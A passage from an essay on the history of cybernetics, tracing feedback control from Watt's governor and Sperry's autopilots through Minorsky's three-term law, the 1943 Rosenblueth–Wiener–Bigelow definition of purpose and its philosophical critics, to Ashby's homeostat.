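# Cybernetics and the distinction between responsive control systems and intelligent agents

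## Feedback control and the first autopilots, to 1942

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948 after the Greek word for a steersman. Its central idea, which came from engineering, is that a machine can measure the result of its own action and use the measurement to correct what it does next. Thermostats, engine governors and autopilots work this way, and engineers call them control systems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often use "agent" to mean something more than a control system, a system that they credit with acting for goals, but they have never agreed on how much more. The founders of cybernetics ascribed purpose to feedback machines from the start, contrary to a common summary of the history in which early feedback machines merely reacted and later ones pursued ends.

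A ship's automatic helmsman shows why it is hard to distinguish a responsive control system from an intelligent agent. An officer sets a course, and when a wave pushes the bow to port, the machine turns the rudder until the ship is back on its heading. The machine could be described as pursuing a goal or as only responding to the compass. Both descriptions fit the rudder's movements, so it helps to know first what the machinery does.

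### The control loop

An on-off thermostat has all the parts of a feedback control system. Its owner sets a dial to the wanted temperature, called the setpoint, which here is 20 degrees. The sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room warms or cools. The difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature is the error. When the room cools to, say, 19.5 degrees, the strip bends far enough to close an electrical contact, which starts the boiler. At 20.5 degrees the contact opens and the boiler stops. This one-degree gap keeps the boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds. The switch and the boiler together form the actuator, the part that changes the world outside the controller. The thermostat has only two responses, whatever the size of the error, and the radiators stay hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the temperature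 swings around the setpoint without settling there.

Heat from the boiler changes the reading that controls the boiler. Engineers call this circle a closed loop, and the feedback is negative because the error produces action that reduces the error. Positive feedback makes a deviation grow, as when a microphone too near its loudspeaker produces a howl. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it runs from six to eight whether or not someone has left a window open. Engineers call that arrangement open-loop, and mechanical clocks are open-loop too. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945, Mindell (1996) compares the clock to a rowing crew whose coxswain has been replaced by a phonograph that plays orders on schedule wherever the boat is.

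According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Ktesibios of Alexandria built a closed loop in the third century BC to keep the water in a clock at a constant level, much as the float valve does in a toilet cistern. By 1624 Cornelis Drebbel claimed to have a furnace that would keep its fire at any chosen temperature.

### Watt's governor and Maxwell's analysis

The speed governor that James Watt introduced for steam engines in 1788 made feedback famous. The engine turns a vertical shaft with a metal ball on an arm at each side. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. If a heavier load slows the engine, the balls sink and the valve opens. Mindell notes that Watt did not think of his governor as a feedback mechanism or a self-regulating system. Later engineers who improved the governor did think of it this way.

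Popular accounts usually say that the governor holds the engine's speed constant. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1868 that it does not quite do so. Maxwell, in *On Governors*, takes an engine with driving power P, resistance R and normal speed V, and supposes that the regulator opposes any excess of speed with a force F times the excess. Once the engine has settled, its speed is

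V + (P − R)/F

More steam therefore means a permanently higher speed. A large F makes the rise small but cannot eliminate it, because the regulator can hold its valve in a new position only while some error remains. Maxwell followed the engineer C. W. Siemens in calling such devices moderators, and he reserved "governor" for a better design. In a governor, the excess speed drives a separate part that keeps tightening a brake while the engine runs too fast and keeps loosening it while the engine runs too slow. That part can come to rest only when the engine runs at speed V, so there is no lasting error.

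The better design could misbehave. Maxwell sorted the possible effects of a disturbance into four: it can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing with growing size, or swing with shrinking size. Only a regulator whose disturbances shrink is of any use. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable strength, and as he turned it up, regulation became quicker and quicker until the governor broke into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell found the condition that prevents this:

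(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the engine, B the inertia of the moving part, Y the friction on that part and G the strength of its brake. If the brake is too strong and the friction too low, the machine oscillates. Maxwell proposed hanging a weight from the moving part in a thick liquid to prevent this. He could not find the full conditions for stability in more complicated machines. Bissell recounts that Routh in England and Hurwitz in Switzerland each derived a general criterion later in the century.

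A controller that always pushes in the right direction can still make matters worse if it pushes too hard or too late. This problem was acute on ships.

### Sperry's gyroscopic pilots

A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel whose axis resists turning, which makes it a steady reference on a moving vehicle. The American inventor Elmer Sperry founded a company in 1910 to exploit the device. His first product was a large gyroscope that reduced the rolling of ships. Earlier stabilizers of this kind were passive and acted only after the ship had gained considerable momentum. Sperry added a pendulum that detected the slightest roll and a motor that tilted the gyroscope while the motion was still small.

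His son Lawrence applied the idea to aircraft. On 18 June 1914 he flew a Curtiss flying boat past the crowd at a safety competition near Paris. According to HistoryNet, it was the only one of the 57 aircraft on the programme with a gyroscopic stabilizer. The device weighed 40 pounds and had four gyroscopes spinning at 7,000 revolutions a minute, according to SP's Aviation. Sperry stood up and raised both hands while his mechanic, Emile Cachin, walked out along a wing. Cachin's weight should have tipped the aircraft over, but it stayed level, and spectators could see the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, moving to compensate (*Aircrew and Automation*, 1985). Both men then climbed out on the wings, and the jury gave Sperry a prize of 50,000 francs, according to Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind*. The stabilizer kept the aircraft level but had no part in deciding where it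 went.

An automatic pilot for ships took longer to develop. Sperry had introduced a gyrocompass in 1911, which found true north from the earth's rotation and was unaffected by the iron and electrical machinery that disturbed magnetic compasses. A sailor still had to read it and turn the wheel. Sperry filed a patent for automatic steering in 1914, but the war interrupted the work. In 1922 the company introduced the Gyro-pilot, which closed the feedback loop by using the compass reading to steer the ship.

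*Self-Steering Ships*, an article in New Zealand's Hauraki Plains Gazette in October 1924, describes how the machine works. When the bow leaves the course, an electrical signal from the compass starts a motor, which turns the wheel and applies rudder. As the ship swings back, the motor reverses to check the swing before she passes her heading. An officer makes a small adjustment to set a new course, and near port the crew disconnects the machine and steers by hand. The article also claims that a hand-steered ship follows a winding track about 25 per cent longer than the straight line. This is hard to believe, because a zigzag of that length would mean steering some 37 degrees off course, first to one side and then to the other.

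The Gyro-pilot also gave the crew new work. One adjustment set how much rudder the machine applied for a given error, another set how strongly it countered the returning swing, and a third let the ship yaw a little in bad weather before any correction began. Mindell counts seven inputs on the bridge, where the helmsman previously had one.

### Minorsky and the three-term law

Sperry's engineers could not calculate why their machine steered ships well. A. L. Rawlings, a director of the company, called the machine's method of meeting the swing "an unscientific dodge" that he had been unable to analyse mathematically. Bennett (1984) quotes him in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, a study of the man who supplied the theory.

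Nicolas Minorsky was a Russian naval engineer who emigrated to the United States in 1918. In 1916 he had measured how slow a turn the human eye can detect, in order to compare people with the gyrometer, his instrument for measuring rate of turn. He carried this comparison into his steering patent. *Automatic steering device* distinguishes how far a ship is off course, how fast it is turning, and how fast its rate of turn is changing. A helmsman can see from the compass how far the ship is off course, but the change in its rate of turn "entirely escapes" his notice. A machine that used only the compass would make a heavy ship zigzag across its course, because the rudder would always take effect too late.

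In a paper of 1922 Minorsky put the helmsman's skill into an equation. Good steering, he argued, was not "so much a question of intuition as of suitable timing", and timing is open to analysis. For small swings a ship obeys

A·α″ + B·α′ + k·ρ = D

where α is the heading error, α′ its rate of change and α″ its acceleration. The rudder angle is ρ, the ship's inertia is A, the water's resistance to turning is B, the power of the rudder is k, and D is a disturbance such as wind. What remains is to choose a rule for ρ. Minorsky compared several. The best made the speed of the rudder, instead of its angle, depend on α, α′ and α″, and one integration turns that rule into the form that engineers use today:

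ρ = a·α + b·∫α dt + c·α′

This is the three-term control law, also called PID control after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The numbers a, b and c set the strength of each term.

On a ship where a is 0.5, the rudder moves half a degree for each degree of heading error. If a steady wind takes 3 degrees of rudder to balance, the proportional term alone supplies that much only when the error is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 degrees, so the ship settles 6 degrees off course. If it came any closer to its heading, the rudder would ease and the wind would push it out again. Doubling a would halve the offset to 3 degrees but make the ship swing harder. Minorsky's general formula for the offset, D/(k·a), has the same form as Maxwell's (P − R)/F, and both offsets have the same cause.

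The integral term adds up the error over time. If b is 0.01, each degree of error adds 0.01 degrees of rudder every second, so at 6 degrees off course the term grows by 0.06 degrees a second. As the ship turns back, the error shrinks and the term grows more slowly, but it stops growing only when the error is zero. By then the integral term supplies the whole 3 degrees, and the ship holds her course with the rudder held at that angle. Sailors had long done this by hand and called it weather helm.

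The rate term, c·α′, reduces overshoot. For example, with no wind and c equal to 2, a ship might be swinging back towards her course at 1 degree a second. At 6 degrees off course, the proportional term gives 3 degrees of rudder and the rate term subtracts 2. At 4 degrees the terms cancel and the rudder is amidships. At 2 degrees the rudder is already 1 degree over the other way, slowing the swing before the ship reaches her course. Sailors called this check helm. In the equation of motion the rate term adds to B, which has the same effect as more resistance from the water. The equation also explained why inventors had made compass-only steering work tolerably on small vessels but had failed on large ones. Under compass-only control, swings die away at a rate set by B/2A, and as ships get bigger their inertia grows faster than the water's resistance, so the swings last longer.

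The integral term can itself make the steering unstable. In the letters used here, Minorsky's main condition for stability is a·(B + k·c) > A·b. If the integral coefficient b is too large, the ship swings wider and wider across its heading, an instability like the one in Jenkin's governor.

Minorsky tested automatic steering for the US Navy on the battleship New Mexico in 1923. A differential gear combined the signals from a gyrocompass and a gyrometer, and the result controlled the rudder. At first the ship kept yawing by about 2 degrees. He could have strengthened the gyrometer's rate signal, but a signal for acceleration was easier to install, and the crew rigged one up while the ship was at sea. After that, the rudder moved by no more than 2 or 3 degrees, so the rudder indicator on the bridge, which could show nothing smaller than 5 degrees, stopped moving.

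These trials are good evidence for the damping terms but no evidence for the integral term, which Minorsky left out. He had called this type of control "unpractical" in his own paper because it cannot hold a ship on course in a steady wind. In 1937 he claimed that the trials had included the integral term, but Bennett checked the circuit diagrams and found that the original report was right. The trials succeeded, but the Navy removed the gear because, a naval captain explained, crews were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering".

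Few engineers knew Minorsky's 1922 paper until he published a series of articles in 1937. In one of them, he showed that Sperry's workaround was an indirect way of feeding in acceleration. Manufacturers of factory instruments had meanwhile developed three-term controllers independently. The Taylor Instrument Company apparently sold the first in 1936.

Minorsky argued in his conclusions that rate control does not anticipate anything, although engineers of the time liked to describe it as anticipatory. The unwanted motion "must necessarily occur before any controlling means can be operative", and the controller merely counteracts it while it is small. By its inventor's own account, then, the most capable steering machine of the 1920s was a responsive system.

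### Instruments, helmsmen and brains

Engineers mostly described control systems in mechanical terms. Minorsky's patent describes a "device" with "controlling means", and Scientific American introduced Lawrence Sperry's invention in *The Sperry Gyroscopic Stabilizer* (1914) under a heading that promised to explain its construction and operation. Elmer Sperry used an animal metaphor, but for the aeroplane rather than its control system, calling the aeroplane a "beast of burden" obsessed with motion. On Mindell's reading, the control system in this picture works like a rider's stirrups, taking independence away from the vehicle and putting it under human command.

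The company's advertising department, by contrast, presented the Gyro-pilot in one advertisement as a sailor looking for work, "sober, intelligent, strictly attentive to business", who did not eat and would work round the clock for 54 cents a day. The nickname "Metal Mike" stuck. Newspapers used similar language. The Hauraki Plains Gazette headlined its article "Passing of the Steersman" and wrote of an automatic helmsman that "knows no fatigue". The Press, in *The Automatic Pilot* (1924), described the liner Berengaria's wheel turning itself in an almost uncanny manner and said that the master compass might be considered in charge of the ship. It added that a man always stood at the wheel in case of emergency.

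Writers mentioned brains less often. Kaempffert, in *How An Aeroplane Is Balanced Part 5*, from a popular book on flying, wrote that in the Wright brothers' automatic balancing device "the human brain is supplanted by the pressure of the air on a ...". He meant that a hinged plate in the wind could do something that had until then occupied a pilot's brain, though the sentence is easy to misread as giving the machine a brain of its own.

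By the 1930s reporters were using the word "robot" for almost anything. Science News (1933) applied it to a new servomechanism at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a powered machine that followed an ink line on paper, and compared the machine to a dog on a trail. When the American pilot Wiley Post flew alone round the world that July, with a Sperry autopilot holding the aircraft steady while he napped, the New York Times announced that commercial flying would be automatic in future. TIME's *Aeronautics Gyroscopic Stabilizer* had described an earlier version of the autopilot as "a reliable instrument", quicker than a sleepy pilot. Sperry took a view close to TIME's in a history it prepared around 1942, which said that the company's products existed to "extend the functions and the skill of the operator".

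### Purpose, intelligence and agency

These descriptions, like those of many later writers, do not distinguish between whether a machine has a purpose, whether it is intelligent, and whether it is an agent. The Gyro-pilot is a good case for separating these questions because their answers may differ.

The cyberneticians would define purpose as direction towards a final condition, which an observer judges from behaviour without asking what the machine experiences. The Gyro-pilot fits this definition well. Gusts from port and starboard produce opposite movements of the rudder, and after either one the ship returns to the same heading. Someone who thinks that purpose requires a mind will reply that the officer had the purpose and built or bought a machine to serve it. A sea trial could not settle this disagreement because it is about the meaning of the word "purpose".

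Intelligence concerns what a system can work out or learn, and the Gyro-pilot shows little of either ability. A rock ahead doesn't change the compass signal, so it doesn't change the rudder, and the machine's adjustments stay where an officer leaves them, however badly they suit the weather. Yet it steered straighter than many experienced sailors. Minorsky's analysis is consistent with two explanations. Steering a straight course may take intelligence, in which case the machine has some, or holding a heading, the part of the job that he reduced to timing, may never have needed intelligence, even in people. The same question has come up whenever a machine has taken over a skilled task.

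Whether the Gyro-pilot was an agent depends on whether it or the officer deserves credit for the steering. The officer chose the course, could change it at any moment and could disconnect the machine by pulling a lever, so the Gyro-pilot looks like a tool the officer used to steer. But between the officer's adjustments, the machine alone moved the rudder. In December 1923 the Otago Daily Times reported in *Steered by Gyroscope* that the steamer Maui had run from Honolulu to San Francisco without a human hand to guide her.

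## Purpose defined as negative feedback, 1943–1959

The Gyro-pilot steered a ship towards a fixed heading set by the officer. Anti-aircraft gunners in 1940 had a harder job, because bombers had become so fast that a shell aimed straight at one would burst well behind it. If a shell took 20 seconds to reach a bomber flying at 100 metres a second, the gun had to point two kilometres ahead of the aircraft. Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to design a machine to calculate where to aim.

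### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, thought the simplest forecast, that the bomber would keep flying straight, was reasonable until the first shell burst, after which the pilot would probably start to zigzag. A pilot who could dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs would be nearly impossible to hit. But too sharp a turn would make him black out or break up the aircraft. His controls also take time to work, because they change only the aircraft's acceleration, which must build up into a change of speed and then of position. And a pilot under fire tends to do what he did in training. The bomber's recent track therefore holds some information about where it will be in 20 seconds.

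Wiener and Bigelow treated the track as a time series, a run of measurements spread over time. If x(t) is the aircraft's position and h is the shell's flight time, a forecast of this kind is a weighted sum of past positions:

forecast of x(t + h) = ∫ k(s)·x(t − s) ds, for s from 0 upwards

The function k(s) sets how much the position s seconds ago counts toward the prediction. Wiener used the calculus of variations to find the k that minimizes the average squared error. This k depends on the statistics of real flights because, as the early designs had shown, a predictor that followed smooth curves better also oscillated more easily and for longer after a small irregularity in the track.

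The two men tried out their ideas on a mechanical computer at the Institute. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success". According to Wiener, conditions in the field did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, although the US government used the mathematics for smoothing data.

The work also required a mathematical description of people, since one man usually aimed the gun and another flew the target. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback was an important part of voluntary action. Someone decides to pick up a pencil without choosing which muscles to contract, and her hand moves so that the gap between it and the pencil keeps shrinking. Her nervous system therefore needs continuous information about the gap, which comes mostly from sensors in the muscles and joints. Syphilis can destroy this sense, and patients without it cannot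 pick up a pencil unless they watch what they are doing.

An engineer would also expect the opposite fault, in which the correction is too strong and the hand swings past its target, as Jenkin's governor did when he turned it up too far. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, of Harvard Medical School, whether any patients moved like this. He answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which doctors often found after injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious fault at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

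Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis. It is fairly good evidence that people guide their reaching movements by feedback, because the engineers had predicted what the fault would look like before they heard of the patients. It is not evidence for or against the claim that having a purpose means being guided by feedback. That claim is about the definition of "purpose", and the three men took it up in their joint paper.

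### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) begin *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by setting aside an object's internal structure. They consider only its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They define behaviour as any change in the object with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything, so they sort behaviour by a series of two-way divisions.

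"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first distinguishes active from passive behaviour by the source of energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw, and a soaring bird is passive because it only uses the energy of the air. The Gyro-pilot, with its electric motor, would count as active.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Many machines are not purposeful by this definition. Engineers design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but its movement does not lead to any particular final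 condition. A gun may hit a target, but it can equally well fire at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. The paper counts every servomechanism as purposeful. It calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", ascribing purpose to the torpedo itself as well as to the navy that fired it.

Purposeful behaviour then divides according to whether signals from the goal can change the action while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from its eye to its brain and muscles in time to alter it. A machine that follows a moving light corrects its path as it goes. Feedback works better than an uncorrected action when the goal moves. But with too little damping, the correction comes so late that it pushes with the swing and enlarges it, as happens with the cerebellar patient's hand.

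"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the feedback branch "teleological". Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation among scientists because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Rosenblueth and his co-authors wanted to keep the idea of purpose without the backward causation. A torpedo steers by its present error, so no future event has to cause its movement.

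The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can sense only how strong the scent is. Prediction is also ranked by order. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it forecasts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. By this count, Wiener and Bigelow's predictor was part of a second-order task, because hitting a bomber with a shell requires forecasting the paths of both.

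It is less clear where a ship's autopilot belongs. Its heading does not move, which puts it with the amoeba. But Minorsky's rule without the integral term can be written

ρ = a·α + c·α′ = a·(α + (c/a)·α′)

With a equal to 0.5 and c equal to 2, as in the earlier example, the bracket is α + 4α′. That is the heading error the ship would have in four seconds if it kept turning at its present rate, so the rudder moves exactly as it would under a simpler controller acting on a four-second forecast. A controller can therefore extrapolate with no added machinery except a measurement of the rate of turn, although Minorsky denied that rate control anticipates anything, and the authors' animal examples of prediction all involve a moving target.

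### Strains in the scheme, and the absence of intelligence

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but on the same page they introduce a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. They explain that some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But they define negative feedback as requiring the current error to control the action, and seeing the target beforehand doesn't meet that definition.

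The other example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is harder to defend. It is a machine set to hit a glowing object, although it cannot detect light. The machine never receives a signal from its goal, so any signals must have gone to the person who aimed it. That makes it look very much like the gun, which the paper had just excluded.

The easiest repair is to drop the sweeping sentence and keep the classification. Purposeful behaviour is then the wider class, and teleological behaviour is the part of it controlled by feedback. The paper's closing pages fit this reading, since they call teleological behaviour "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". The common summary, that the cyberneticians defined purpose as negative feedback, fits the sweeping sentence better than it fits the classification as a whole.

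The phrases "intrinsically purposeful" and "may be interpreted" are also in tension, because an interpretation is made by the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later developed this idea into a theory of belief. Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because people know purpose from their own voluntary actions. Someone who decides to drink chooses the drinking, and the muscle movements follow. They called this a physiological fact. But people know it from the inside, which the paper's method required observers to ignore.

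"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) attributed purpose to feedback machines but did not call them intelligent. The word "intelligence" does not appear in the paper, and the closest concept is high-order prediction. The paper suggested that a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit might partly separate other mammals from humans. In a robot built to behave roughly like an animal, it said, learning and memory "would be quite rudimentary", and no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary. But it held that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms, and that nobody had so far found a qualitative difference between the two.

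### The steersman

By 1947 the group around Wiener and Rosenblueth included mathematicians, engineers and physiologists, who often used different words for the same idea. Every existing name for their subject leaned too far towards one discipline, so Wiener coined "cybernetics" from the Greek *kybernetes*, a steersman. He chose it partly as a tribute to Maxwell, whose paper on governors he considered the first significant work on feedback, because "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. He also chose it because ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback machines.

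The steering engine that Wiener honoured in the name "cybernetics" needed a human steersman, unlike an automatic helmsman such as the Gyro-pilot. A sailor turns the wheel, which opens a steam valve, and the steam moves the tiller until the tiller's movement closes the valve. If friction holds the tiller back, the valve admits more steam, so the tiller ends up at the angle the sailor chose, almost regardless of the load.

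### Taylor's compass needle

Wiener's book drew attention to the 1943 paper, which led to criticism. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought that the success of cybernetics had given the paper a significance that was not apparent when it came out. He went through it almost line by line in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder consecutively. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little, "if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

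Some objections were small. For example, Taylor noticed that under the 1943 definition, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. A tighter definition would fix this.

His compass needle is a much better objection. Someone who pushes a needle away from north will see it swing back, overshoot a little and settle. A pendulum does the same after a gust of wind. Both return to a final condition after a disturbance, as the Gyro-pilot's ship does. The mathematics is on Taylor's side here. In calm weather, a ship whose rudder angle is proportional to her heading error obeys

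A·α″ + B·α′ + k·a·α = 0

A compass needle obeys the same equation for small swings, with its inertia in place of A, friction in place of B and the magnetic pull in place of k·a. An observer could not tell from the shape of the recorded swings alone whether an autopilot or a magnet had produced them.

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that the needle is passive, since its energy comes from outside. But they conceded that it "appears to be desirable" to regard the needle's motions as purposeful (quoted in von Glasersfeld, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, 1990). The concession does not fit their scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful.

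Von Glasersfeld thinks they conceded too much, because the earth's magnetic field wholly determines where the needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback controller compares what it senses with a reference value of its own. An officer can set the Gyro-pilot's ship on any heading by turning the dial, but nobody can change where a compass needle rests without changing the field around it. An observer could discover this difference from outside by turning the dial. Von Glasersfeld also accuses Taylor of misunderstanding feedback, and the charge is partly justified. Taylor accurately quotes the 1943 definition, including the part about error relative to a goal, but his paraphrase leaves out the goal and says only that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing".

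Another answer is that purpose comes in degrees. According to *Teleology*, a Cambridge University Press book on the metaphysics of goals, Rosenblueth and Wiener took this view in 1950, and the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later took it too. The degree depends on the range of disturbances a system can correct for. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but not after being lifted out of the bowl. A homing missile can correct for a far wider range of disturbances. Nagel also required the states of a system's parts to be independent of one another. A pendulum does badly on this test because its displacement determines the force that pulls it back, whereas a ship's rudder can in principle be at any angle on any heading.

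Given the 1950 concession, a sliding scale seems more honest than a sharp distinction, but it means that "purposeful" only ranks servomechanisms above pendulums and no longer separates them from the rest of physics. Not everyone will accept such a scale. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, starts from the idea that we can readily tell a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, from a pendulum returning to rest, which has none.

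*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a counter-example of Rosenblueth and Wiener's own, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. In his rejoinder, Taylor still held that it is difficult to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His own account of purpose relied on belief and desire, but he used these terms so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had "believed" it would hold. He also pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

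### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, published *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953. He argued that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had already made a similar distinction about the clock and the gun. Jonas would class the torpedo with the gun, because it is the navy that wants to sink a ship, and the torpedo's sensors and rudders make it a very good instrument for doing so.

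For Jonas, the torpedo has no stake in the result. An animal must eat to survive, so it has needs, and these connect what it perceives with what it does, whereas wiring makes that connection in the torpedo. Better sensors would improve the torpedo's aim without making the outcome matter to it.

In 1969 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask made a claim that could serve as a reply. As von Glasersfeld reports, Pask held that any system with a purpose *for* it also has a purpose *in* it. Von Glasersfeld's example is a cigarette lighter, which has in it the purpose its inventor prescribed for it. But this argument counts too many things as purposeful. A lighter has no feedback, and by the same reasoning a clock would have a purpose in it too, which is close to the view that Rosenblueth and his co-authors had called untenable.

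A better reply is that the torpedo, unlike the lighter, measures how far it is from a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. Von Glasersfeld says this too, but he grants that the user always sets the goal state for machines, from thermostats to automatic pilots. He also quotes, with apparent approval, the philosopher Gertrudis van de Vijver's view that a genuinely purposive system has to construct the representation of its purpose itself. Accepting that view nearly concedes Jonas's conclusion, though because of where the goal comes from rather than because machines lack needs.

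Jonas rejects the cybernetic definition of purpose, but his argument doesn't refute the claim that a torpedo has a purpose in that sense, because the definition leaves out what matters to the torpedo. His own criterion depends on needs rather than skill, so a bacterium would qualify but a machine with no needs would not, however well it predicted or learned.

### Goals that do not exist

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem that the definition could not avoid by leaving out experience. The 1943 account requires signals from the goal, but a cat may crouch for an hour at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is plainly after a mouse, yet there is none to send signals or for the cat to reach a "definite correlation" with. A torpedo that runs out of fuel on its way to a ship is an easier case, because the ship is there and the torpedo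 was steering by it. *Teleology* treats goal failure as the most serious difficulty for cybernetic accounts and credits Scheffler, among others, with raising it.

Scheffler's other problem arises when a behaviour has too many possible goals. A torpedo that strikes a ship has reached the ship, the noise of its propellers and a particular patch of sea, and each is a final condition. Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 paper supports a partial answer, which is to change the circumstances and see what the behaviour follows. If the ship moves and the torpedo turns after it, the patch of sea was not the goal. If the crew tows a noisemaker behind the ship and the torpedo turns towards that, the goal was the noise. This test works only where someone can separate the candidates, and it can give an odd answer, because the navy that fired the torpedo meant to sink the ship.

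The usual answer to the missing mouse is to put the goal inside the system. Von Glasersfeld takes this from William Powers, whose *Behavior: The Control of Perception* appeared in 1973. Powers held that a feedback system acts to make what it senses match an internal reference. A torpedo in an empty sea still has such a reference, perhaps equal loudness in its left and right microphones, so it can have a goal without a target. But its goal is then a pair of matching readings, and the description no longer includes the ship. An observer would also generally have to look inside the torpedo to find the reference, and the method of 1943 ruled out looking inside.

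One could give up that method and still keep feedback. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that Taylor and Scheffler had mainly attacked the black-box approach and the word "teleological", and that both sides had largely taken the concept of feedback for granted.

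## Adaptive machines and grades of goal-seeking, 1948–1971

In 1948 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could correct both errors in the thing it controlled and mistakes in its own connections. Ordinary feedback controllers can do only the first. Ashby illustrated this with an autopilot, which keeps an aircraft's wings level only if a mechanic has connected it to the ailerons the right way round. With the connections reversed, it responds to a small roll to the right by rolling the aircraft further to the right until the aircraft turns over.

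### The homeostat

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depends on where the magnet points. A valve turns that voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. Each unit continuously sends its current to the other three and back to itself, and coils in each unit use the currents it receives to push its magnet.

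Each connection has one control for the direction of the push and another for its strength. Some combinations of settings let the magnets come to rest in the centre and return there when someone displaces one. Under other combinations, each movement adds to the next, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Up to this point the machine is a complicated feedback controller that a person has to adjust. Ashby then added a second loop. He gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions and wired each position to values he took from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps to its next position. The switch can step only every two or three seconds, which gives each new setting time to take effect. Once the magnets stay within their limits, the relays stay open and the switches stop. The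 four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Its first loop corrects the magnets, and its second loop changes the first whenever the corrections fail. He thought that, in principle, an ultrastable autopilot could be connected to the ailerons at random and would still end up keeping the aircraft level.

In one demonstration, Ashby fed a single unit's output back into itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, and the switch moved one step to a setting that happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth succeeded. He also tried complications he had not thought of while building the machine, such as tying two magnets together with a light glass fibre while three units were running. The system became unstable and then found settings that worked with the fibre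 in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

In another demonstration, Ashby imitated training. He pushed the first magnet and watched the second. If the second moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third magnet past its limit, which made the switches step. After two punishments the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it did so again in the later tests.

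Whether the machine learned anything is debatable. According to Di Paolo (2006), an observer can describe an ultrastable system as one complex regulator that withstands both frequent small pushes and occasional changes in its conditions. The observer can equally describe it as a simple regulator that reorganizes itself when conditions change, and only under this description has it learned. Ashby had made a similar point about spontaneity. An observer who watches only the magnets sees the machine change its way of behaving without any visible cause, while one who also watches the switches sees a single mechanism following fixed rules throughout.

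### A blind search

Critics called the homeostat's search blind, and Ashby himself described most of the faults behind that criticism. Each new setting is different from the last but no better, and a failure gives no indication of which setting to try next. If the machine adapts to one set of conditions and then to another, it loses the first adaptation and must start again if the old conditions return. It also changes its settings only after it has left its limits, so it would do nothing to avoid a magnet position that released a powerful spring and wrecked it.

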